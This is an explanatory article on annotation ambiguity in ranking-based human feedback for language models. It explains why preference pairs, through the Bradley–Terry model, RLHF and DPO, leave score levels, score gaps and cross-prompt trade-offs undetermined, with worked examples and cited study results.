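# Annotation ambiguity in ranking-based human feedback

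## What a ranking label records

Annotation ambiguity is a weakness in the data that developers use to train language models on human judgement. Usually, a person reads two or more responses to the same prompt and marks which is best. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to two problems with these rankings. Long responses tend to differ in both their strengths and their faults, so it is often unclear which should rank higher. Even when one response is clearly better, the ranking doesn't show what the best possible response would have been.

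Rankings are used late in a model's training. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then usually fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. Such answers are expensive to collect, and for qualities like tone or tact there is seldom one correct answer to copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives these as reasons for adding a further stage. In this stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses that the model has produced, and developers train it towards the ones people prefer.

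People find it easier to compare responses than to grade them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a rater who cannot tell whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the more accurate of two. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that relative judgements come naturally to people and are easier to collect than absolute ones, but carry less information.

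### One label from start to finish

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator prefers GPT-4's response.

The training data includes only the prompt $x$, the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$ from this episode. This triple, called a preference pair, doesn't include the annotator's reason. It would be the same whether the annotator chose based on the name, since Zuma had left office in 2018, or liked the fuller answer or the advice to check.

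Projects collect ranking labels in different ways. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes a procedure in which both responses come from the model that the developers are about to train. Some annotation screens ask how strongly the annotator prefers one response, for instance on an eight-point scale, but Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that most teams reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training. Lambert also reports that in most of the popular datasets for methods like DPO (below), the annotator is a strong language model rather than a person.

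An annotator can also rank more than two responses at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed annotators between four and nine responses per prompt and used the rankings to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. If the order is B, D, A, C from best to worst, the pairs are B over D, B over A, B over C, D over A, D over C and A over C. Response A, ranked third of four, loses two of these pairs and wins one. The winner of a pair is only the response ranked higher of the two, so it may not be very good.

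The pairs from one ranking also overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They then processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged over them, which stopped the overfitting and reduced computation.

### From comparisons to scores

A ranking label is a fact about two responses, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each one. Most developers bridge the gap with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that the scores set the odds of each choice:

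$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 for $y_1$ gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

Nobody observes the hidden scores. They are an assumption about how the choices came about, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, stress that comparisons from people or from AI judges need not arise in this way. In practice developers fit the scores anyway. They take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters $\phi$ of this reward model to make the recorded choices as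 probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $\log$ is the natural logarithm and $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. The loss on a pair is small when the winner scores well above the loser and large when the order is wrong. The table works this out for the South African pair, with invented scores.

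| Score of the Ramaphosa response (winner) | Score of the Zuma response (loser) | Difference | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| −8.5 | −10.5 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The top row might show an untrained reward model, which has the order wrong. Training could move it to the middle row or equally well to the bottom row, where both scores are ten points lower but the loss is the same, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged 0. A score from such a model does not measure absolute quality, and *From Approximation to Emergence* advises against reading it that way.

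With the reward model in place, the developers train the policy, meaning the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses. They look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

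The left-hand term is the average score of the responses the policy produces. The other term is a penalty for drifting from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model is only reliable on responses similar to those it learned from.

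### The same label without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), starts from a known result: for any given reward, the policy that best satisfies the objective above is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, take the reference policy, raise the probability of responses with high reward, lower the others, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for the reward gives

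$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is expensive even to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone. The winner and the loser share a prompt, so the term drops out when one subtracts their rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing except that difference. Putting the policy in place of the score gives the DPO loss:

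$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \rho_\theta(x, y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(x, y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, and $\rho_\theta(x, y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the Ramaphosa response and halves that of the Zuma response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside the sigmoid is $0.1 \times (\log 2 - \log \tfrac{1}{2}) \approx 0.14$, and the loss falls to about 0.63.

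Each update pushes the probability of the winner up and that of the loser down, and pushes harder when the policy currently has the pair in the wrong order. The formula does not depend on whether $y_w$ is true or even adequate. Neither does the reward-model loss, because both methods use the same triple and can use only the information in it.

### The clock tower

Yu and colleagues were mainly concerned with hallucination in models that answer questions about pictures. A response hallucinates when it describes things the picture does not show. Their example asks for a detailed description of a photograph of a clock tower. In the passages they print, response A describes a large tower with a clock face on each side, showing 11:50, and orange and pink flags that add a festive touch. Response B gives the time as about 11:20 and mentions flags in the top left corner and several people scattered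 through the scene.

The correct time is 15:26, but response A and response B both get it wrong. One says 11:50, which is half an hour closer, and the other says 11:20, which is closer on the minute hand. Response A also describes too many clock faces and gets the colours of the flags wrong. Response B puts the flags in the wrong corner and describes people behind the buildings, where the corrected version has trees. To rank the responses, an annotator has to decide which of these errors are worse. Yu and colleagues write that annotators usually cannot agree on an overall ranking of responses like these, and that this makes existing datasets worse.

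They put this down to a mismatch of scale. Good and bad descriptions differ in short segments, such as a time or a colour, while the label covers the whole response. They divide the difference between a winner and a loser into what the annotator really prefers (accuracy, say), superficial features that happen to go with winning (certain favourite words), and chance variation in phrasing. A single overall verdict mixes all three. Their remedy was to have annotators correct the faulty segments instead of ranking responses.

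The other half of the problem would remain even if the choice were easy. Suppose every annotator preferred response B. The dataset would then record a description with 11:20 as the winner and one with 11:50 as the loser. The label would be correct, but no one could work out the correct time, 15:26, from it. Lambert notes that the winner in preference data is often only better than the alternatives shown, not correct. He adds that a model can still learn from a pair in which both responses are wrong, provided the label is good. Such a pair is therefore still useful, but it contains less information than the word "preferred" might suggest.

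### Two questions

Annotation ambiguity can be about which response is better or about what the best answer would be. These questions are easy to confuse, but either can have a clear answer when the other does not.

If response A had described the flags and the clock faces correctly, the time would be its only mistake. A careful annotator would easily choose it over the unchanged response B, which has three errors. The preferred description would still wrongly give the time as 11:50. The label would record that A is better than B, but someone who has only the text of the prompt and the preference pair could not say what the best description would be.

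Knowing the correct answer doesn't help an annotator much in ranking the original pair. An annotator who reads the dial properly and looks closely at the flags knows that it is 15:26 and could write an accurate description, but still has to decide whether invented people are worse than wrong colours. There may be no correct ranking of the two responses, even though it is clear what the best answer would be.

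This second annotator also shows that the phrase "the best answer is unknown" is ambiguous. The annotator may know the best answer, but a ranking label records only the choice between A and B, so that knowledge is lost.

More annotators would help with only one of the two questions. A vote among fifty people might establish whether A or B is better overall, or show how evenly opinion divides. But if the candidate set (the responses shown to the annotator) contains only 11:50 and 11:20, no number of votes will produce the correct answer, 15:26. Even if a response with 15:26 were in the set and won, the stored triple would not record that this winner was correct, so it would look the same as a triple in which 11:50 won.

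## Why a correct ranking does not identify the best answer to a prompt

Some annotation ambiguity would remain even if annotators made no mistakes. Suppose every response to one prompt has a true score, and the annotator always picks the response with the higher score. Even with thousands of these labels, a developer wouldn't know how good the winning responses are or how much better they are than the losing ones. A better response might also exist that nobody showed the annotator.

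### The level of the scores

On a scale where 5 is the lowest acceptable score, a pair of responses scoring 9 and 7 gets the same label as a pair scoring 3 and 1, because the label records only which response won. Either response in the first pair would serve the user, but neither in the second would.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot separate these cases. Add any constant $b(x)$ to every score for the prompt $x$, and write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two original scores:

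$$\frac{e^{r_1 + b(x)}}{e^{r_1 + b(x)} + e^{r_2 + b(x)}} = \frac{e^{b(x)}\,e^{r_1}}{e^{b(x)}\,\big(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}\big)} = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Adding $b(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$ doesn't change the probability of any choice, because the factor $e^{b(x)}$ cancels. *From Approximation to Emergence* also proves this. With $b(x) = -6$, scores of 9 and 7 become 3 and 1, and the model predicts an 88% chance of the same winner either way. Collecting more labels doesn't show which set of scores is right, because every possible label has the same probability under both. The constant can differ between prompts because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt.

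An ordinary preference pair has no reference point for absolute quality, but developers could provide one by adding a response of known quality to the candidate set. Suppose they decide that "I can't tell from this picture" is worth 5. A perfect annotator would rank the responses worth 9 and 7 above it, and those worth 3 and 1 below it.

### Responses that nobody sampled

The best answer can also be missing from the candidate set, as 15:26 was for the clock tower. Suppose a model reads the dial correctly in 5% of its responses, and each response is an independent draw. The chance that all four responses in a set are wrong is $0.95^4$, or about 81.5%. The annotator still names a winner in those sets, and that winner gives a wrong time even when the label is accurate.

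| Responses in the set | Pairs in a full ranking | Chance that at least one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9.8% |
| 4 | 6 | 18.5% |
| 9 | 36 | 37.0% |
| 14 | 91 | 51.2% |
| 45 | 990 | 90.1% |

Most datasets store pairs, which are the worst case in the table. Out of 10,000 pairs from this model, about 9,025 would contain two wrong times, 25 would contain two correct times, and 950 would contain one of each. Only the labels for those 950 pairs would show a correct time ranked above a wrong one.

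Real prompts vary in difficulty, which makes coverage worse. If a model always succeeds on one prompt in twenty and always fails on the other nineteen, its average success rate is still 5%, but a set of four responses contains a correct one only 5% of the time. Sampling forty-five responses instead of four would not raise that percentage.

The response correctly ranked first may also fall short of the best answer. If there are no ties, the winner among four random responses is better, on average, than 80% of the model's responses to that prompt. This holds for any model, including one that always gets the time wrong. The ranking compares the winner only with other responses from the same model, and the model may almost never write the best answer.

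A reward model can score responses that no annotator saw, so developers can use it to search for the best answer. How well this works depends on which responses the annotators compared. Suppose they compared A with B and C with D, but compared no responses across the two pairs. If each response's score can vary independently, adding any constant to the scores of both C and D contradicts no label, so the data don't determine whether A ranks above C. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training recovers the right preference probabilities for pairs that annotators compared, provided the model fits, but the reward model has to generalise to other pairs.

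Pukdee and colleagues also measured how much this matters in practice. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. They then computed each dataset's "connectivity", which is roughly how well its comparisons determine the score differences that matter in the test.

| Training dataset | Average gap between scores | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
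|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP produced the smallest gaps between scores but did better than both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety and so cover fewer of the topics in UltraFeedback's prompts. Four datasets are too few to establish a general rule, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test used its own kind of prompt. The correct answers in the test also came from another reward model. Still, the result fits the theory that labels help most with responses similar to the ones annotators compared.

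### The size of the gap

The order of the responses that annotators compared shows which one is best, but not by how much. The ideal policy depends on that margin because developers train the policy to maximise the score while penalising it for drifting from the reference policy. If they trained it only to maximise the score, the order would be enough, because the ideal policy would always give the top response.

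The formula for this ideal policy appeared above as the starting point of DPO. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation. Fix the prompt and leave it out of the notation. The task is to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$ that sum to 1 and maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

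Add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y)$, and set the result to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to". *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a proof that no other policy does as well. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, dividing one probability by the other gives the odds:

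$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\; e^{\,(r(y_w) - r(y_l))/\beta}$$

Adding a constant to both scores leaves these odds unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it never changes the ideal policy. Changing the gap between the scores does change the policy. The table shows how often the ideal policy would give the winning response if these were the only two responses and $\beta = 1$.

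| Reference policy gives the winner | Ideal policy, gap of 1 | Ideal policy, gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 73% | 99.3% |
| 10% of the time | 23% | 94% |

The order is the same in all four cases, so it doesn't determine which of these policies to aim for. In the bottom row, it doesn't even determine which response the policy should give more often. The reference policy is nine times as likely to give the worse response, and the better response becomes more likely only if the gap exceeds $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

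A weaker penalty makes small differences in score matter more. With $\beta = 0.1$ and two responses that have equal reference probabilities, the higher-scoring response gets 73% of the probability if the gap is 0.1 and 99.995% if it is 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that training the policy can therefore magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the top response takes all the probability, so the order alone is again enough to determine the policy.

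No algorithm can work out from a ranking alone how much better one answer is than another. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) makes the general point that if several functions put the options in the same order, any method that uses only comparisons receives the same feedback and takes the same steps on all of them.

Knowing the gaps would also help to rank pairs that nobody compared. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B. It follows that B is better than C, which we couldn't infer if we knew only that A beat both.

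### Learning the gap from disagreement

The argument so far has an important limit: it assumes that annotators never err. If they do err, and the Bradley–Terry model describes their errors exactly, their disagreements reveal the gap. Let $P$ be the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Rearranging the formula gives

$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \log \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

If 731 of 1,000 annotators prefer $y_1$, the gap is about 1. If 993 do, it is about 5.

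*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for agents that take many steps. Annotators compare trajectories, which are records of what an agent did and what happened. If they compare all the possible trajectories from the start of the task, and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, different reward functions can still fit an infinite amount of data, but they all lead to the same optimal policies.

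If annotators can also compare fragments of trajectories, their comparisons determine the reward of everything that can happen, including its level. A fragment can be empty, and an empty fragment has a total reward of zero, so it gives a reference point, like the response worth exactly 5 in the earlier example. People who rank a language model's responses have no empty response to compare with, so the constant $b(x)$ remains unknown.

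This constant doesn't affect the choice among the responses that annotators compared, because it cancels in the odds above. A developer who knew every comparison probability could work out the ideal policy over those responses without knowing whether they scored 9 and 7 or 3 and 1. The absolute level of the scores matters only for other decisions, such as whether to show a user the winning response or keep looking for a better one.

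Annotators who make the right kind of mistakes provide more information than annotators who make none. A perfect annotator always prefers the better response, whether the gap in reward is 1 or 5. Skalse and colleagues point out that noiseless comparisons contain only ordinal information, while Bradley–Terry noise reveals the size of the gap because the error rate depends on it.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to perfect labels produces a meaningless gap. If annotators always prefer one response, the formula implies an infinite gap. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, note that the ideal policy would then never give the rejected response, however strong the penalty. The training loss for a pair is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. For a pair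 on its own, the final gap depends on when training stops, whatever the true gap was.

### A safe action and a risky one

Perfect labels can even lead to the wrong decision. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove this with a small example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. An agent can take a safe action, which always earns 0, or a risky one, which has a 50% chance of losing 10 and a 50% chance of winning $r_{\mathrm{win}} > 0$.

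Annotators see the three possible outcomes and compare them without error. Winning beats the safe outcome, and the safe outcome beats losing. This order is the same for every positive $r_{\mathrm{win}}$, but the best action is not:

| Value of $r_{\mathrm{win}}$ | Order of the outcomes | Average reward of the risky action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | win, safe, lose | ½ × 11 − ½ × 10 = 0.5 | risky |
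| 9 | win, safe, lose | ½ × 9 − ½ × 10 = −0.5 | safe |

A reward model that set $r_{\mathrm{win}}$ to 9 when the true value was 11 would match every label in an infinite dataset and still lead to the wrong action.

This is consistent with Skalse and colleagues, who also note that noiseless comparisons are insufficient when outcomes depend on chance. With Bradley–Terry noise, the labels in the two cases would differ only slightly. Annotators would mistakenly prefer the safe outcome to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if $r_{\mathrm{win}}$ were 11, and about once in 8,100 if it were 9. This difference would be detectable with infinite data, but probably not with a few thousand comparisons.

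Knox and colleagues attribute the failure to annotators ranking only outcomes, when the agent must choose between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with probabilities attached. If annotators judged the decisions instead, even noiseless labels would be enough to identify the better action. With $r_{\mathrm{win}} = 11$, such an annotator would prefer the risky action even after seeing it lose, because it was the right choice at the time. With $r_{\mathrm{win}} = 9$, they would prefer the safe action even after seeing the risky one win.

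A language model faces a similar choice when it can suggest either a quick repair that usually works but sometimes destroys a file, or a slow one that always works. The penalised objective has the same structure even when the responses themselves involve no uncertainty, because the policy gives each response with some probability and is therefore itself a lottery. The problem grows when a single model must trade quality on one prompt against quality on another. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even unlimited noiseless comparisons can leave such a model far from the best achievable performance.

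Knox and colleagues also describe a case where the unknown constant causes harm. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 points to every step turns the loss into a gain of 1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Annotators who compare stretches of equal length would give the same labels under both rewards, because the added points cancel out. Developers usually avoid this problem with language models by giving one score to the whole response, but it could return if they scored each step of a long task and let the model decide when to stop.

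### Where real datasets fall short

The proof by Skalse and colleagues needs annotators to judge every pair so many times that the share of votes settles at the true probability. Real datasets have far fewer judgements per pair. Fisch and colleagues expect one annotation per pair in many practical situations, or at most a few. The experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judgements of each response, which many open datasets did not have. In one dataset the experiments used, most comparisons had a single annotator, so only a small part was usable.

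Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found the same shortage when looking for datasets in which different groups had judged the same items. PRISM, the source of the South African example, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 provides combined scores without showing who gave them. MultiPref was more useful, with four judgements on each of its 10,461 pairs, two from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, which nobody could have discovered if MultiPref had kept only one label per pair.

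With a single label, the observed share of votes is 0% or 100%, and the formula converts either into an infinite gap. Four labels give a better but still crude estimate, because a unanimous vote suggests a larger gap but doesn't rule out a small one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, four annotators would all choose the better response 97% of the time if the gap were 5, and 29% of the time if it were 1.

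Reward models partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs. If a thousand prompts each have one response with a source and one without, and annotators choose the sourced one 73% of the time, a reward model can learn that a source adds about 1 point to a response's score. This works only if a source adds about the same amount on every prompt. Kaufmann and colleagues note that standard training relies entirely on such generalisation to learn how strong a preference is.

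Skalse and colleagues stress that their result also relies heavily on annotators' errors following the Bradley–Terry formula. Real labels do seem to contain errors. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an independent reward model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. The reward model may be wrong about some of the remaining 20–30%, and the figure doesn't show whether the disputed pairs were close calls.

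Errors that are unrelated to the gap between two responses can't be used to estimate it. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026) considers comparisons with a bounded chance of error. Suppose annotators choose the better response 90% of the time however large the gap is, perhaps because they sometimes click the wrong button. A majority vote among five of them would then give the right order 99% of the time, but the extra votes wouldn't help estimate the gap. The Bradley–Terry model would infer a gap of about 2.2 for every pair, whether the true gap was 1 or 5.

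Some patterns of preference fit no set of scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may also fit badly when someone creates the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. In their simulations with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the model and 6.6 points when they did not. More data reduced the error in both cases, but in the second case some error would remain however much data they added.

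Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response is a more direct way to learn the gap in quality. In HelpSteer3, annotators rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test of these ratings that set aside one annotator's judgement and checked whether, when the others all agreed on the winner, stronger ratings from them made that annotator more likely to agree too. The results supported the ratings as a relevant signal but did not establish that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. They also could not show whether a strong rating reflects a large gap in quality or a modest gap on a prompt where judgements vary little, because nobody can observe the true gap.

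## Why correct rankings do not settle trade-offs between prompts or between people

A model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so a training step that improves one response can make another worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) saw this when they tracked the loss on 100 held-out preference pairs during an ordinary DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with.

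Some of these losses may be worth accepting for larger gains elsewhere. To decide which, a developer needs to know how much each gain and loss matters, but a ranking label shows only which response was better.

### Two models and two prompts

Whitfill and Slocum imagine two models answering the same three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has better spelling or style on the other two. They value avoiding the error at 100 and each of the smaller improvements at 0.2. Model A is better overall, by 100 to 0.4, but a method that counted wins would choose model B because it wins on two of the three prompts.

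They prove that no method can always avoid this kind of mistake if ranking labels are its only data. The proof needs just two models that differ on two prompts. The first model gives the better response to prompt $x_1$, and the second gives the better response to $x_2$. Two developers might agree on which response is better for every prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. The developer who cares more about $x_1$ wants the first model, and the other wants the second. Their labels would be identical, so any training method would give them both the same model, which would be the wrong model for one of them.

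The argument applies to datasets of any size and to any algorithm, including RLHF and DPO. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt still does not change which model is better, but the labels also do not determine how the scores on different prompts compare in scale. If every score for $x_1$ were 100 times larger, a perfect annotator would give the same labels, but which model is better could change. A developer who knows that medical prompts matter more can give them extra weight in training, but that knowledge has to come from outside the labels.

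### A strategy that seldom comes first

The theorem shows that mistakes must sometimes happen, but not how serious they are. Zhao and colleagues estimate their severity with a simplified picture of training. They assume that a model has already learned a set of strategies for answering, and that training only changes which strategy it uses on which prompts. The model can't distinguish all prompts from each other, so it has to use the same strategy on many of them.

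One of their examples has three prompts that look the same to the model. The values below are invented but follow the same pattern.

| Strategy | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The careful strategy is the best single choice, although it doesn't come first on any prompt. RLHF would lead to the direct strategy, because it wins the most comparisons. The labels don't show that the careful strategy loses narrowly on the first two prompts and beats the direct one by a wide margin on the third.

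Zhao and colleagues think this may explain why preference data has been less useful for teaching models to reason. A model that often backtracks to check and revise its work wastes effort on easy problems but avoids some errors on hard ones. The researchers generated two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Each label could be right, since a shorter route to the same answer is usually better, but together the labels would discourage a habit that helps on harder problems. The experiment used a model as its annotator and did not train on the resulting labels, so it supports only the claim that answers with backtracking tend to lose comparisons.

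They also prove that, for any pretrained model and training method, there is some standard of quality by which the best achievable model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, provided there are many more prompts than the model can tell apart. A few ratings on a common scale would help a great deal, because the number needed to keep the loss within a constant factor grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

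### When choice frequency hides importance

Annotators' errors can reveal the gap between two scores if the errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. In principle, this would also settle trade-offs, since the model puts every gap on the same scale. But Whitfill and Slocum argue that the resulting gaps would often be wrong.

Nearly everyone would choose the better response whether the improvement corrects an obvious spelling error or replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. If 99 out of 100 annotators did so in each case, the Bradley–Terry model would infer a gap of $\log 99$, or about 4.6, for both improvements. It would infer a gap of 0.2 for the spelling correction only if about 55% of annotators preferred the corrected version. Choice frequency measures how easily people can tell which response is better, which can be very easy even when the difference is trivial.

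Even if errors depend on importance, they may not depend on it in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Zhao and colleagues consider annotators who choose each response in proportion to its value, so that a response worth 2 beats a response worth 1 two-thirds of the time. A response worth 200 would beat one worth 100 equally often, even though the improvement is a hundred times larger. They prove that unlimited data of this kind can still lead to a poor choice of model.

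Kaufmann and colleagues, however, argue that if reward models learned arbitrary gaps, RLHF would struggle to produce policies that work well on new prompts, and in practice it often succeeds. This success suggests that choice frequency carries some information about importance on ordinary prompts. It is weaker evidence about the spelling and medical examples, where both choices are nearly unanimous.

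### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum address this by asking annotators how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. The instructions define this as the highest price they would still be happy to pay. Money is a scale people already know, and an improvement worth \$5 should matter as much as five improvements worth \$1. The steps of an ordinary rating scale need not add up this way.

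Their training method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), replaces the DPO loss on each pair with

$$\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \rho_\theta(x, y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(x, y_l)\big] - w\Big)^2$$

where $w$ is the stated payment and $\rho_\theta$ is again the ratio of a response's current probability to its reference probability. Training widens the gap between the winner and the loser until it matches $w$. Ordinary DPO has no such target. Whitfill and Slocum prove that reward-model training on payments would select the best model if the payments were accurate and covered every pair of responses to every prompt.

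Five hired annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave over 25,000 judgements on responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They estimated that naming a payment took 6–10% longer than choosing a winner. One high payment, 6.34 after rescaling, was for a proper answer to a question about data structures where the rejected response was a spreadsheet error message. A low payment of 0.13 was for a slightly more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family".

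Whitfill and Slocum then compared CDPO with DPO in several ways:

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model the annotator preferred (401 cases) | 83.29% | 90.27% |
| Same test, only where the methods disagreed (48 cases) | 33.33% | 91.67% |
| Scored the preferred response higher on new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same test, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Won against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

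The test with 401 cases is the most direct check of whether payments help with trade-offs. Annotators compared two models that differed on three prompts. They gave a preference and a payment for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Both methods had to set a single number, the weight on one model rather than the other. Here DPO amounts to choosing the model that wins on more prompts. Counting wins gave an acceptable answer in about five cases out of six, so the order alone was quite useful, but payments did better in the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed. The percentages for those cases add up to more than 100 because a tie counted as a success for both methods.

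This is good evidence that annotators' payments agree with their own overall judgements. It is weaker evidence about training, because nobody updated a language model in this test. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it looked promising, so the result may be somewhat too favourable.

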